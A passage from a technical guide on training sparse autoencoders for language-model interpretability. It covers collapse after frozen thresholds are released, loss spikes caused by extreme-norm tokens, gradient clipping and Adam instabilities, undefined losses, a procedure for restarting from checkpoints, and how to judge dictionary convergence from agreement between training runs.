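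| Width | Initial threshold | Resets | Steps recorded | Collapsed | Degraded | Onset after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.1 | No | 450,000 | 6 of 16 | 0 | 4 steps |
| Full | 0.3 | No | 450,000 | 21 of 24 | 0 | 28 steps |
| Full | 0.5 | No | 450,000 | 17 of 24 | 0 | 8 steps |
| Full | 1.0 | No | 225,000 | 8 of 8 | 0 | End of record |
| Full | 0.001 | Yes | 225,000 | 0 of 8 | 2 | End of record |
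| Full | 0.5 | Yes | 200,000 | 0 of 8 | 2 | End of record |
| Half | 0.001 | No | 250,000 or 450,000 | 8 of 16 | 4 | Scattered, up to 130,000 steps |
| Half | 1.0 | No | 225,000 | 8 of 8 | 0 | End of record |
| Half | 0.001 | Yes | 225,000 | 0 of 8 | 0 | None |
| Half | 0.001 | Yes | 450,000 | 0 of 48 | 0 | None |

Half-width runs without threshold resets also failed, so halving the dictionary did not protect the reported half-width runs. Those runs also differed from the reported full-width runs in their starting thresholds, which were 0.001 instead of 0.5, and in their use of threshold resets.

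Wieciech and colleagues also conclude that collapse becomes more common as the initial threshold rises. This is only roughly true of full-width runs without resets, where the collapse rate rises from 38% at a threshold of 0.1 to 88% at 0.3, falls to 71% at 0.5, and reaches 100% at 1.0.

### How firmly the release is the trigger

The evidence is strongest for full-width runs with initial thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5 and an 80,000-step freeze. In the six new runs with this freeze, the onset came 0 to 4 steps after the thresholds were released. The new runs with shorter freezes cannot be used to confirm this timing, because the onset rule applies only from step 45,000. By then, the thresholds had been training for 5,000 steps in one group and 45,000 in the other.

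The 16 runs with an initial threshold of 1.0 do not fit the pattern. Under the rule, their onset falls at the end of the recording, 145,000 steps after the release. If a run's error first rises at the end, it cannot have been far above the baseline for a tenth of the later steps, so these runs presumably count as collapsed because their final R² was below 0.5. They may have failed late or never reconstructed well.

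The onset is the point where the damage starts, and the loss of quality can still be small then. The variance at this site is about 1.14, so an error that triples from 0.01 to 0.03 lowers R² only from 0.991 to 0.974.

Even so, thresholds can move only slightly in 8 steps. If Adam updates them at the run's learning rate of 0.0003, 8 full steps add up to 0.0024, or about 0.5% of an initial threshold of 0.5. They could move about five times as far if the optimizer kept counting steps during the freeze, because Adam's bias correction would then have faded, as it does for resampled latents. These larger steps cannot be the whole cause of the collapse, since the runs without a freeze collapsed too.

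A small shift can still matter if thousands of thresholds move in the same direction at once. In the stable half-width autoencoders, a latent's gate value lies within 0.05 standard deviations of a threshold on 0.023% to 0.062% of tokens, depending on the site. About 4 to 10 of the 16,384 latents are therefore close to switching on or off per token, compared with about 64 that are active.

During the freeze, the gate bias βᵢ moves both edges of the dead zone in the same direction, apparently without harm. Releasing the thresholds also lets training widen or narrow the dead zone. If most dead zones widened together, L0 would drop while the error rose. Anyone releasing frozen thresholds should therefore log L0 and the average threshold at every step for the first few hundred steps afterward.

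### Do dead latents cause the collapse?

Wieciech and colleagues conclude that dead latents introduce the instability and that resetting thresholds suppresses it. The instability probably arises because resampled latents get new weights but keep thresholds that suited their old ones.

Collapse or degradation was much more common in runs without resets. Among half-width runs that started at 0.001, 12 of 16 without resets collapsed or degraded, compared with none of 56 with resets. Among full-width runs that started at 0.5, 17 of the 24 reported runs without resets collapsed, compared with none of 8 with resets. If resets made no difference and the runs were independent, a split this extreme in the full-width runs would occur by chance about once in 1,600 times.

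The timing is hard to reconcile with this mechanism. Until the release, every threshold has its initial value, so resetting one changes nothing. The next resampling comes thousands of steps after the release, so until then, full-width runs with and without resets should behave alike if their other settings match. But in most runs without resets, the error tripled within a few steps.

Two explanations are plausible. The error may have risen in both groups, but the first resets reversed the increase before it counted as sustained. Alternatively, the pilot runs with resets may have differed from the reported runs in some other way. The loss curves for the first 10,000 steps after the release would show which is right.

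Dead latents also cannot raise the error directly in those first steps, because they add nothing to the reconstruction and their thresholds receive no gradient. The initial rise must come from latents that already fire, possibly including some that were resampled shortly before the release. The explanation fits the scattered failures of the half-width runs better, because there was time for thresholds to drift and for resampling to replace latents' weights while keeping their drifted thresholds. The immediate and late failures may have different causes.

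The other sites show that many dead latents are not enough to cause a collapse. None of these full-width runs used resets, and all dead fractions are for an L0 of about 64.

| Site | Initial threshold | Dead latents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | 0.1 | 0.8% | Stable |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | 0.5 | 77% | Stable |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | 1.0 | 0.5% | Stable |
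| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | 0.001 | 0.6% | Stable |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | 0.15 | 63% | Stable |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | 0.5 | 40% | Collapsed |

Both attention sites had more dead latents than the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, but only the residual stream site collapsed. The attention sites also had learned thresholds, and their resampled latents also kept their old thresholds. If dead latents are part of the cause, something else about the residual stream must make them lead to collapse there.

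The evidence that resets protect full-width dictionaries is also incomplete. The 16 full-width runs with resets were recorded for only 200,000 to 225,000 steps, at most half the length of the reported runs, and 4 of them degraded. Under the rule, the onset for these 4 also falls at the end of the recording. But a run counts as degraded only if it spent more than a quarter of its later steps above three times the baseline, so the degradation probably began earlier, in bursts too short to count as sustained. Nobody knows whether these runs would have collapsed by step 450,000.

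Wieciech and colleagues leave testing every combination of width, initial threshold and resets to future work. That experiment would show which settings matter but not whether dead latents cause the collapse. A more direct test would take one full-width checkpoint at step 80,000 and continue it in four ways: unchanged, with resets, with resampling switched off, and with thresholds released only for latents that had never been resampled. If the run still collapsed with resampling off, old thresholds on resampled latents could not be the cause. If it collapsed in every branch except the last, the latents resampled before the release would be the likely cause.

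### Choosing the initial threshold

Wieciech and colleagues recommend a small initial threshold combined with resets to keep training stable. In their ablations, however, they recommend starting between 0.1 and 1.0 and warn that starting near zero wastes latents. The stable half-width runs started at 0.001, a hundredth of the lowest value in that range.

The warning comes from full-width autoencoders trained without resets at the MLP output of Pythia-1B, compared at an L0 of 64 over three seeds.

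| Initial threshold | R² | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.715 | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.733 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.741 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 4.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.744 | 7.8% |

Tiny and very wide dead zones both produce dead latents, probably for different reasons. With a tiny dead zone, almost every latent fires on almost every input. While the thresholds are frozen, a latent can become sparse only if its gate scale αᵢ shrinks until most gate values fall inside the dead zone, which also shrinks its contribution to the auxiliary reconstruction. With a very wide dead zone, some latents rarely or never fire at the start, so they receive little or no gradient.

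Resets might repair the damage done by a small threshold, but Wieciech and colleagues tested resets at this site only with an initial threshold of 0.1, where they changed neither R² nor the dead fraction. At the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, the half-width runs that combined an initial threshold of 0.001 with resets still had about 15% dead latents, 10 percentage points more than ordinary gated autoencoders of the same width. This was the only one of the six sites where the two-sided design had more dead latents than its one-sided counterpart.

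Part of the conflict may come from stating thresholds as absolute numbers. A threshold applies to gate values, whose size depends on the activations. The published errors imply that MLP output activations in SmolLM3-3B have about a fifth of the spread of those in Pythia-1B. A threshold of 0.001 is therefore larger relative to the activations in SmolLM3-3B, which may help explain why it left only 0.6% of latents dead there.

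It makes more sense to compare the threshold with σ, the standard deviation of the gate values before training. If gate values are normally distributed around zero and both thresholds equal δ, a latent initially fires on a fraction 2Φ(−δ/σ) of inputs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This fraction is 92% at δ = 0.1σ, 32% at δ = σ and 0.3% at δ = 3σ. The test run of the untrained autoencoder, described in the section on checking activations, can also provide the actual firing rates.

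The evidence favors resets more strongly than small initial thresholds. In the full-width runs with resets, initial thresholds of 0.001 and 0.5 gave the same result, with no collapses and 2 of 8 runs degraded. A reasonable default is therefore to turn resets on and choose the initial threshold that leaves the fewest latents dead in a short trial run. The trial has to continue well past the release, since some half-width runs failed more than 100,000 steps after it.

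## Loss spikes and numerical failures, and how to restart a run

The loss can also jump at a step where nothing in the schedule changes. A single unusual token or a division by zero can cause this.

### How one token can dominate a batch

Squared error grows with the square of an activation's norm (its length). If an autoencoder misses the same proportion of every token, a token with 100 times the usual norm adds 10,000 times the usual squared error. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, its share of the total is

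$$\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000 + 4{,}095} \approx 71\% .$$

At 10 times the usual norm the share is 2.4%, and at 1,000 times it is 99.6%.

The token's share of the gradient can be even larger. Weight gradients also grow with the square of the norm, but the gradients from ordinary tokens partly cancel each other. If they point in random directions, the sum of 4,095 of them is only about 64 times as long as one of them, so the extreme token's gradient is about 156 times as long as that sum.

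Language models produce such tokens routinely. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) study massive activations in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. These activations often exceed ordinary values by several orders of magnitude but affect only a few dimensions of a few tokens. The dimension-level outliers that Simon and colleagues measure with γ, by contrast, shift every token. Massive activations come mainly from a feed-forward block that strongly amplifies inputs along one direction. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, such a block in layer 7 adds the extreme values, and blocks in layers 35 and 36 cancel them. An autoencoder trained on almost any layer in between will encounter these values.

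Unusually large activation norms occur most often at the first token of a sequence. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found norms more than 10 times larger at the first position than elsewhere, except in the earliest layers and the last one. They used sequences of 64 tokens, so a batch of 4,096 tokens would contain about 64 first tokens. If those had 10 times the usual norm and every token had the same relative error, the first tokens would account for 61% of the squared error.

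Tokens that appear in every batch distort training steadily but are unlikely to cause spikes, because the autoencoder soon learns them. First positions were especially easy to reconstruct. If the relative error on a token with 100 times the usual norm falls to a tenth of the level for ordinary tokens, its share of the squared error drops from 71% to 2.4%. A rare extreme token, perhaps from a corrupted document, is more likely to cause a spike.

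### Rescaling inputs and removing tokens

Many setups multiply all activations by one constant. Anthropic chooses it so that the average norm is √n, where n is the activation's dimension. Lieberum and colleagues set the average squared norm to 1, and so does *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. Raw norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so a common scale lets the same sparsity coefficient work on more of them. Scaling doesn't change the ratio between tokens' norms, so the extreme token still supplies 71% of the squared error.

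Tokens with extreme norms can distort the constant used to normalize activations. If one token in 64 has 100 times the usual norm, setting the average squared norm to 1 leaves ordinary tokens with a norm of only 0.08. Removing special tokens before computing the constant therefore makes sense. Lieberum and colleagues exclude activations from padding and from the markers that begin and end a text.

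Gao and colleagues scale each token separately to norm one, which removes the imbalance completely. They believe a main effect is to give the first positions less weight. The method discards each token's original norm, so the code has to multiply it back in after decoding. In the ESM3 experiment described earlier, scaling every token to a common norm also reduced the number of concepts the autoencoder recovered.

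Dropping the first position is simpler, but whether it works depends on the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance along the direction in which activations vary most. Without first positions, this share fell from 97% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B but was still 99.7% on Qwen-2.5-7B. A model like Qwen needs a norm-based filter, such as one that drops every token whose norm exceeds 10 times the median. That limit is a rule of thumb, so the log should record how many tokens the filter removes.

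An autoencoder trained without these tokens may reconstruct them badly, so it is safer to keep the original activations at those positions when patching reconstructions into the language model. Gao and colleagues found that replacing activations damaged the model's predictions more at the first position than at other positions, even though the relative error was lower there.

Delisle and Tan keep all tokens but remove the dominant direction from the autoencoder's input, then add it back to the output. This should also tame extreme tokens. If a token has 100 times the usual norm and 99.99% of its squared length lies along that direction, the remainder has an ordinary norm. At the same sparsity, the method reduced the damage to the language model by up to 44%. It reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% on the other models tested. They did not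 test whether it prevents loss spikes. They mention that one gated autoencoder on Qwen diverged in ordinary training, but give no cause.

The dominant direction can also keep R² high when an autoencoder has collapsed. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the standard autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. An autoencoder that reconstructed only this direction, and predicted the average for everything else, would still have an R² of about 0.999. The classification rule from the section on measurement would not count this as a collapse. On such a model, R² should also be logged with the dominant direction removed.

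### What gradient clipping limits

Gradient clipping shortens a gradient g whose norm exceeds a limit c:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

Clipping does not change the gradient's direction. In the earlier example, the 4,095 tokens other than the extreme one still contribute less than 1% of the clipped gradient's length, so the autoencoder learns almost nothing about ordinary tokens from that batch.

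In plain gradient descent, clipping at c limits the movement to c times the learning rate. Adam divides by √v, as described earlier, so the size of a spike matters only relative to the parameter's recent gradients. K is the ratio of the spike to those gradients. The table shows how far one spike moves a parameter, in multiples of the learning rate, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, and ordinary gradients before and after the spike.

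| K | Movement in the first step | Total movement | Size of ordinary steps just afterward | Size 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 95% | 98% |
| 23 | 1.9 | 19 | 81% | 91% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 30 | 30% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 3% | 5% |

Clipping helps more by protecting v than by limiting the total movement, which Adam already does. After an unclipped spike with K = 1,000, the affected weights' steps shrink to 3% of their normal size and take thousands of updates to recover.

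A spike can still move some weights far after clipping, because the gradient from one token is concentrated on the few latents it activates. Suppose a token activates 64 latents in a dictionary of 32,768, and clipping reduces its gradient to the usual norm. If the usual gradient is spread evenly over all latents, each of the 64 now receives √(32,768/64), or about 23, times its usual gradient. According to the table, this one token moves their weights by 19 times the learning rate. Only a tenth of that movement happens in the first step, so the loss can keep rising for a dozen or more steps after the bad batch.

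The right gradient-clipping limit depends on the input scale. For the same weights, inputs with a norm of √n produce encoder and decoder gradients n times as large as inputs with a norm of 1. With 4,096 dimensions, a limit of 1 on Anthropic's scale (norm √n) corresponds to about 0.0002 on Google's (norm 1). A common approach is to log the gradient norm before clipping for a few thousand steps and set the limit at several times the median.

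### What large runs needed

Gao and colleagues needed gradient clipping to prevent instability and divergence at higher learning rates when they scaled up their GPT-4 autoencoders. They did not use it on GPT-2 small. Clipping substantially affected runs optimized for a fixed compute budget, but not runs trained to convergence.

The highest learning rate at which their autoencoders converged was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents. A 512-fold increase, from 32,768 latents to 16.8 million, therefore lowers the limit by a factor of about 23. They searched for good learning rates at small sizes and extrapolated to large ones. The best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget. Keeping a running average of the weights let them use slightly higher rates.

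In April 2024, Anthropic suggested that a better initialization might make clipping unnecessary. Its January 2025 setup has the new initialization described earlier but still uses clipping.

| | Input scale | Default learning rate | Batch size | Clipping limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Average norm √n | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,048 or 4,096 | 1 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Average squared norm 1 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,096 | None listed |
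| Anthropic, January 2025 | Average norm √n | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 32,768 | 1 |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Average squared norm 1 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,096 | None listed |

The newest of these settings are from McDougall and colleagues, who use one learning rate for dictionaries from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. By the square-root rule, the learning-rate limit for the largest dictionary is an eighth of the limit for the smallest, so a single rate works if it is low enough for the largest. They also changed the schedule, mainly by lengthening the warmup of the sparsity penalty from 10,000 to 50,000 steps.

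Neither Anthropic nor Google reports comparing these setups with and without clipping. Clipping adds almost no computation, so it is a sensible precaution, especially for wide dictionaries or high learning rates.

### Loss spikes that Adam creates

Loss spikes can occur without unusual data. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, produced them on the function ½θ², which has constant curvature and involves no batches.

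As training succeeds, gradients shrink and v shrinks with them. Adam's effective learning rate, α/√v, therefore grows. On this function, training is stable only while the effective rate stays below

$$\frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{1-\beta_1},$$

which is 38 for β₁ = 0.9. In their experiments, the loss began to spike when the effective rate reached about 38, whatever the learning rate.

Above the limit, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the gradients grow. When β₂ is close to 1, v reacts too slowly to shorten the steps right away, because it mostly reflects older, smaller gradients and keeps falling. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, training crossed the stability limit at step 782, but v did not begin to rise until step 845. Once v rose, the steps shrank and the loss recovered. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, the loss oscillated only slightly.

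Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in small fully connected networks, image classifiers, and language models with 10 million and 187 million parameters. Lowering Adam's β₂ reduced the number of spikes in the larger language model. In a small network, raising Adam's constant ε to 0.1 at the start of a spike eliminated the spike. They report no tests on sparse autoencoders.

The mechanism could plausibly affect autoencoders, where v shrinks whenever a latent stays inactive, but the remedies need care. Gao and colleagues average gradients over batches of 131,072 tokens, which makes the gradients very small, so they set ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ or lower. If √v is typically 10⁻⁶, raising ε to 0.1 would shrink Adam's steps by a factor of 100,000 and nearly stop training.

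Lowering β₂ to 0.99 is a milder change that would also reduce the maximum distance one isolated gradient can move a weight, from about 32 to 10 times the learning rate. But all four setups in the table above use 0.999, and Gao and colleagues found no major benefit from tuning β₂. Lowering it is worth trying when the gradient norm climbs over dozens of steps and many different batches, rather than jumping in a single step as it does with an extreme token.

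### Undefined losses

Gao and colleagues found that the AuxK loss became NaN only at large scale, and they set it to zero when this happened. They do not give a cause, but one possibility is the per-token normalization of the auxiliary error, which divides by the size of the main autoencoder's error. If the main autoencoder reconstructs a token perfectly, this gives zero divided by zero.

Ghost gradients can also cause division by zero. Their scaling factor divides by the length of the dead latents' combined output, which is zero when no latents are dead. A common safeguard is to add a tiny constant to the denominator. For example, McDougall and colleagues add 10⁻⁸ when they divide by a measure of how much the reconstruction changes the language model's predictions.

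If a loss term is undefined (NaN), the code has to leave it out before computing gradients, because multiplying it by zero still gives NaN. Gradient clipping also fails when the gradient norm is infinite, because the scaling factor becomes zero and zero times infinity is NaN. The most reliable protection is to check the gradient norm before each update, skip the update if the norm is infinite or undefined, and count the skipped updates.

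Number formats can cause the same trouble. The largest value in the standard 16-bit format is 65,504, so squaring any number above 256 gives infinity. Massive activations can easily exceed 256. Lieberum and colleagues use 32-bit precision throughout.

Overflow inside Adam is harder to notice because the weights and the loss still look normal. If a squared gradient becomes infinite, Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, stays infinite and every later step for that weight is zero. A check for non-finite values should therefore include the optimizer's state.

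### The restart procedure

A run does not need to be restarted after a loss spike if the loss and the fraction of dead latents return to their earlier levels within a few hundred steps. If they do not, the following procedure can be used to find the cause and save most of the run.

| Step | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save | Store regular checkpoints with the optimizer state | General practice |
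| 2. Locate | Find where the loss or gradient norm first left its usual range | General practice; Wieciech and colleagues define an onset rule for autoencoders |
| 3. Inspect | Check the token norms in that batch and any scheduled change at or shortly before that step | Published evidence on autoencoders for resampling and threshold release; general practice for the batch |
| 4. Go back | Load a checkpoint from before the onset | Published evidence on language models |
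| 5. Rerun | Change one thing and train past the onset | General practice |

Chowdhery and colleagues (2023), cited by Bai and colleagues, found that restarting a large language model's training from an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batch at the loss spike could reduce the problem. No one has tested whether this works as well for autoencoders.

A checkpoint should contain the weights, Adam's two running averages and its step counter. It should also contain the position in the data and in every schedule, the state of the random number generator, and a record of when each latent last fired. Loading only the weights resets Adam, so the first update can move every weight by the full learning rate, even weights that had nearly settled. If the optimizer state is missing, a short learning-rate warmup makes the first updates smaller.

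A hypothetical TopK run has 32,768 latents, k = 64, a batch size of 4,096 and a clipping limit of 1. It is scheduled for 200,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 5,000. The training script resamples dead latents at step 61,000, and soon afterward the loss rises and does not come back down.

| Step | Loss | Gradient norm before clipping | Largest token norm, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
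| 61,239 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 61,240 | 0.69 | 47 | 100 |
| 61,241 | 0.21 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 61,255 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 61,500 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 65,000 | 0.26 | 0.4 | 3 |

The spike starts at step 61,240. The loss of 0.69 is what one token with 100 times the usual norm would produce at the same relative error. The loss is almost normal at the next step, but it then climbs again as Adam's momentum keeps moving the affected weights. Clipping reduces the gradient norm from 47 to 1, which is still more than three times its usual value.

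The two suspected causes are the token and the resampling 240 steps earlier. The researcher loads the checkpoint from step 60,000 and trains three copies to step 65,000.

| Change | Loss at step 61,240 | Loss at step 65,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Extreme token removed | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Resampling skipped | 0.69 | 0.26 |

The unchanged copy is essential because it tests whether restarting from the checkpoint reproduces the spike. If it had not spiked, we could not have credited a good result in another copy to the change made there. Here the spike returns, and only removing the token prevents it. The three copies took 15,000 steps in total, or 7.5% of the planned run.

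The researcher can now add a norm filter to the data pipeline and continue from step 65,000 of the copy without the token. If skipping the resampling had prevented the spike but removing the token had not, the researcher would next restore the resampling but replace fewer latents at a time. If all three copies had spiked, the researcher would go back to an earlier checkpoint and test a lower learning rate or a lower β₂, but not both at once.

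## Deciding when the dictionary has converged

A flat loss curve shows that reconstruction has stopped improving, but the latents may still be changing direction. This matters to anyone who plans to interpret them individually.

### Why the loss levels off first

Some changes to a dictionary don't affect the loss. Suppose activations point equally often in every direction of a plane, and three latents cover the plane with directions 120° apart. Turning all three by 60° leaves the average loss unchanged, yet the cosine similarity between each old direction and the nearest new one is only 0.5. Two runs can end with different versions because both versions have the same average loss.

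Other changes lower the loss too little to notice. Suppose a latent should fire with strength 1 on one token in 100,000, but its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the correct one. Even at the best activation strength, it leaves a squared error of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 on those tokens. Correcting the direction would lower the squared error averaged over all tokens by only about 0.000005.

Dictionary directions can move a long way late in a run. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) finds that the directions near each of 384 features moved by about 20° between steps 5,000 and 10,000. Average scores can also be almost identical across runs that found different features. At step 10,000, the average recovery score differed by at most 0.0054 between three seeds, but 55% of the features were recovered by only one or two of them.

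### Mean maximum cosine similarity

Comparing two runs requires a score that ignores the order of the latents, which is arbitrary. Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) takes each decoder direction in one dictionary, finds the most similar direction in the other, and averages these best matches. For dictionaries A and B with m directions of length one,

$$\text{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \; a_i \cdot b_j .$$

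Let A contain (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let B contain (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The best matches for A's directions have cosine similarities of 1 and 0.6, so MMCS(A, B) is 0.8. The best matches for B's directions have similarities of 1 and 0.8, so MMCS(B, A) is 0.9. The second score is higher because both of B's directions match (1, 0), while nothing in B matches (0, 1) well. Computing the score both ways helps reveal this. One-to-one matching, which Paulo and Belrose prefer, uses each direction only once and gives 0.8, though they found little difference between the two methods on real dictionaries.

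The score also needs a baseline, because random dictionaries don't score zero. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, but for each latent, MMCS keeps only the largest of m cosines. With 2,048 latents in 128 dimensions, the largest is typically about 3.4 standard deviations, or 0.30. With 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.14. A score of 0.30 would therefore be no better than chance in the smaller space, but about twice the chance level in the larger one.

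### How long agreement takes

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu tracked MMCS during training and compared it with this random level. The ICML website lists the paper but does not indicate whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop.

The main experiment uses a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The reconstruction loss levels off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). At that point, the dictionaries of TopK autoencoders trained with different seeds agree no better than random ones. Agreement then climbs for more than 1,000 epochs and levels off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. Stopping when the loss flattened would have ended training after less than 2% of the epochs it took for agreement to level off.

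Liu also tested three Pythia language models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At layer 21 of the largest, agreement between runs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level after enough training, for all dictionary sizes between 1.3 and 10 times the effective rank. With less training, there had appeared to be a limit on how large a dictionary could be and still agree between runs.

The higher multiple does not mean that the Pythia dictionaries agree more closely. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, so the effective rank is at most 1,024 and the largest dictionary has at most about 10,000 latents. The random level is then no higher than about 0.12, so the raw score is below 0.57. A report should include both the multiple and the raw score.

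#### The spike after resampling

When Liu resampled dead latents, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, above the 0.73 that ordinary training eventually reached, and then fell below the baseline. Liu calls the jump an artifact of the training dynamics rather than a sign of learned structure.

One likely cause is that resampling points new latents at badly reconstructed inputs. If both runs reconstruct the same inputs badly, their new latents start with similar directions before those latents are trained. Later training moves those directions apart. The effect should be strongest on a small dataset, or when a few extreme inputs account for most of the draws. Duplicates would also raise MMCS, since many copies in one dictionary can match a single direction in the other.

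A reading taken soon after resampling should not count toward convergence. It is safer to wait until resampling has ended for good, then check that the value stays stable over a long stretch of training.

Agreement between encoder weights can be equally uninformative. In Neel Nanda's replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, the rarely firing latents described earlier share one encoder direction across seeds. They would get a high reproducibility score based on encoder weights, although removing them barely affected performance.

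### Do different seeds find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both match it to the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had convincing explanations, so a single run probably misses features that a person could interpret. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

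Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They want researchers to report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their score is the average absolute cosine similarity between latents matched one-to-one between runs. It reached about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, far above the random level.

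The two results conflict less than they seem to. One is an average cosine of 0.80, and the other is the share of latents that pass a strict test. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more. For each design, Song and colleagues picked the settings with the highest final agreement, so 0.80 shows what careful tuning can achieve rather than what to expect from an ordinary run.

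Their theoretical argument is weaker support. They prove that two TopK dictionaries must match, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct the data perfectly, the encoder recovers every sparse code, and the data contain enough combinations of features. The theorem guarantees this match for a special set of k(m choose k)² examples. For their toy problem, with m = 16 and k = 3, that is 940,800 examples, but they used 50,000. For a real dictionary, the number is larger than any possible dataset. Dictionaries can still agree without the guarantee, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

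In the same toy problem, agreement between standard ReLU autoencoders peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63, so more training does not always improve agreement. Both scores are modest, because random dictionaries of 16 directions in 8 dimensions would score roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

#### Which design agrees most

Song and colleagues found the highest agreement with TopK and BatchTopK, but Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. The largest study of seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), supports Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights, and compared other designs at the same layer. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a direction whose cosine similarity to it is at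 least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

At nearly equal explained variance, ReLU does better than TopK in the first two rows and JumpReLU does better than TopK in the last two, though ReLU and JumpReLU both use more latents per input than TopK. The disagreement with Song and colleagues may come from rare latents. Their standard autoencoders had many latents that seldom fired and matched poorly, which lowered the average. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both measurements on the same dictionaries.

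Rare latents also match less closely across runs in TopK dictionaries. In one pair of runs by Song and colleagues, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. This is probably because rare latents have few tokens to learn from.

#### Whether the other latents matter

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much latents matter by switching them off. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. This removed about 1.6 times as many firings from the unstable group. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions.

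The test measures average damage, so a latent for a rare but important event would hardly affect the result. Unstable latents also respond more often to punctuation, capital letters and word fragments, which may interest researchers less.

In the main setup, more training reduced the share of unstable latents, but that share leveled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens, so a stopping rule that requires every latent to recur might never be met.

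### Several dictionaries may be equally valid

Two runs can disagree without either being wrong. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 true features. Each dictionary matched the true features at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The extra latents allowed several good matches for the same feature, so different runs could end up with different ones.

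Gerasimov and colleagues find another form of ambiguity, in which individual unstable latents rarely recur but as a group span similar lower-dimensional subspaces in every run. To test whether a shared subspace could cause instability, they built synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in the same plane. Runs with different seeds recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. As in the earlier example with three directions, the runs recovered the same plane but divided it differently. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

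*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, interprets an average cosine of about 0.35 as a sign of "different but equally valid decompositions". It adds that its findings about where causal effects are concentrated are stable across seeds of the physics network. But it didn't test this across seeds of the autoencoder, so the result doesn't directly show that different dictionaries support the same conclusion. In a layer with about 100 dimensions, 0.35 could also be close to the level expected by chance.

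An earlier version of the paper by Song and colleagues, *Position* (2025), accepts that perfect agreement is unrealistic and that exploring a single run is useful, but argues that claims about causes or safety need features with measured stability. This seems right for claims about one latent, but a claim about a whole subspace or about reconstruction can hold even when individual directions differ between runs.

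Measuring agreement also reveals a failure that written explanations do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but some still received high scores for their automatic explanations.

### A stopping rule

The rule below combines the loss, the fraction of dead features and agreement between runs. Its thresholds are reasonable starting points, but nobody has tested them together.

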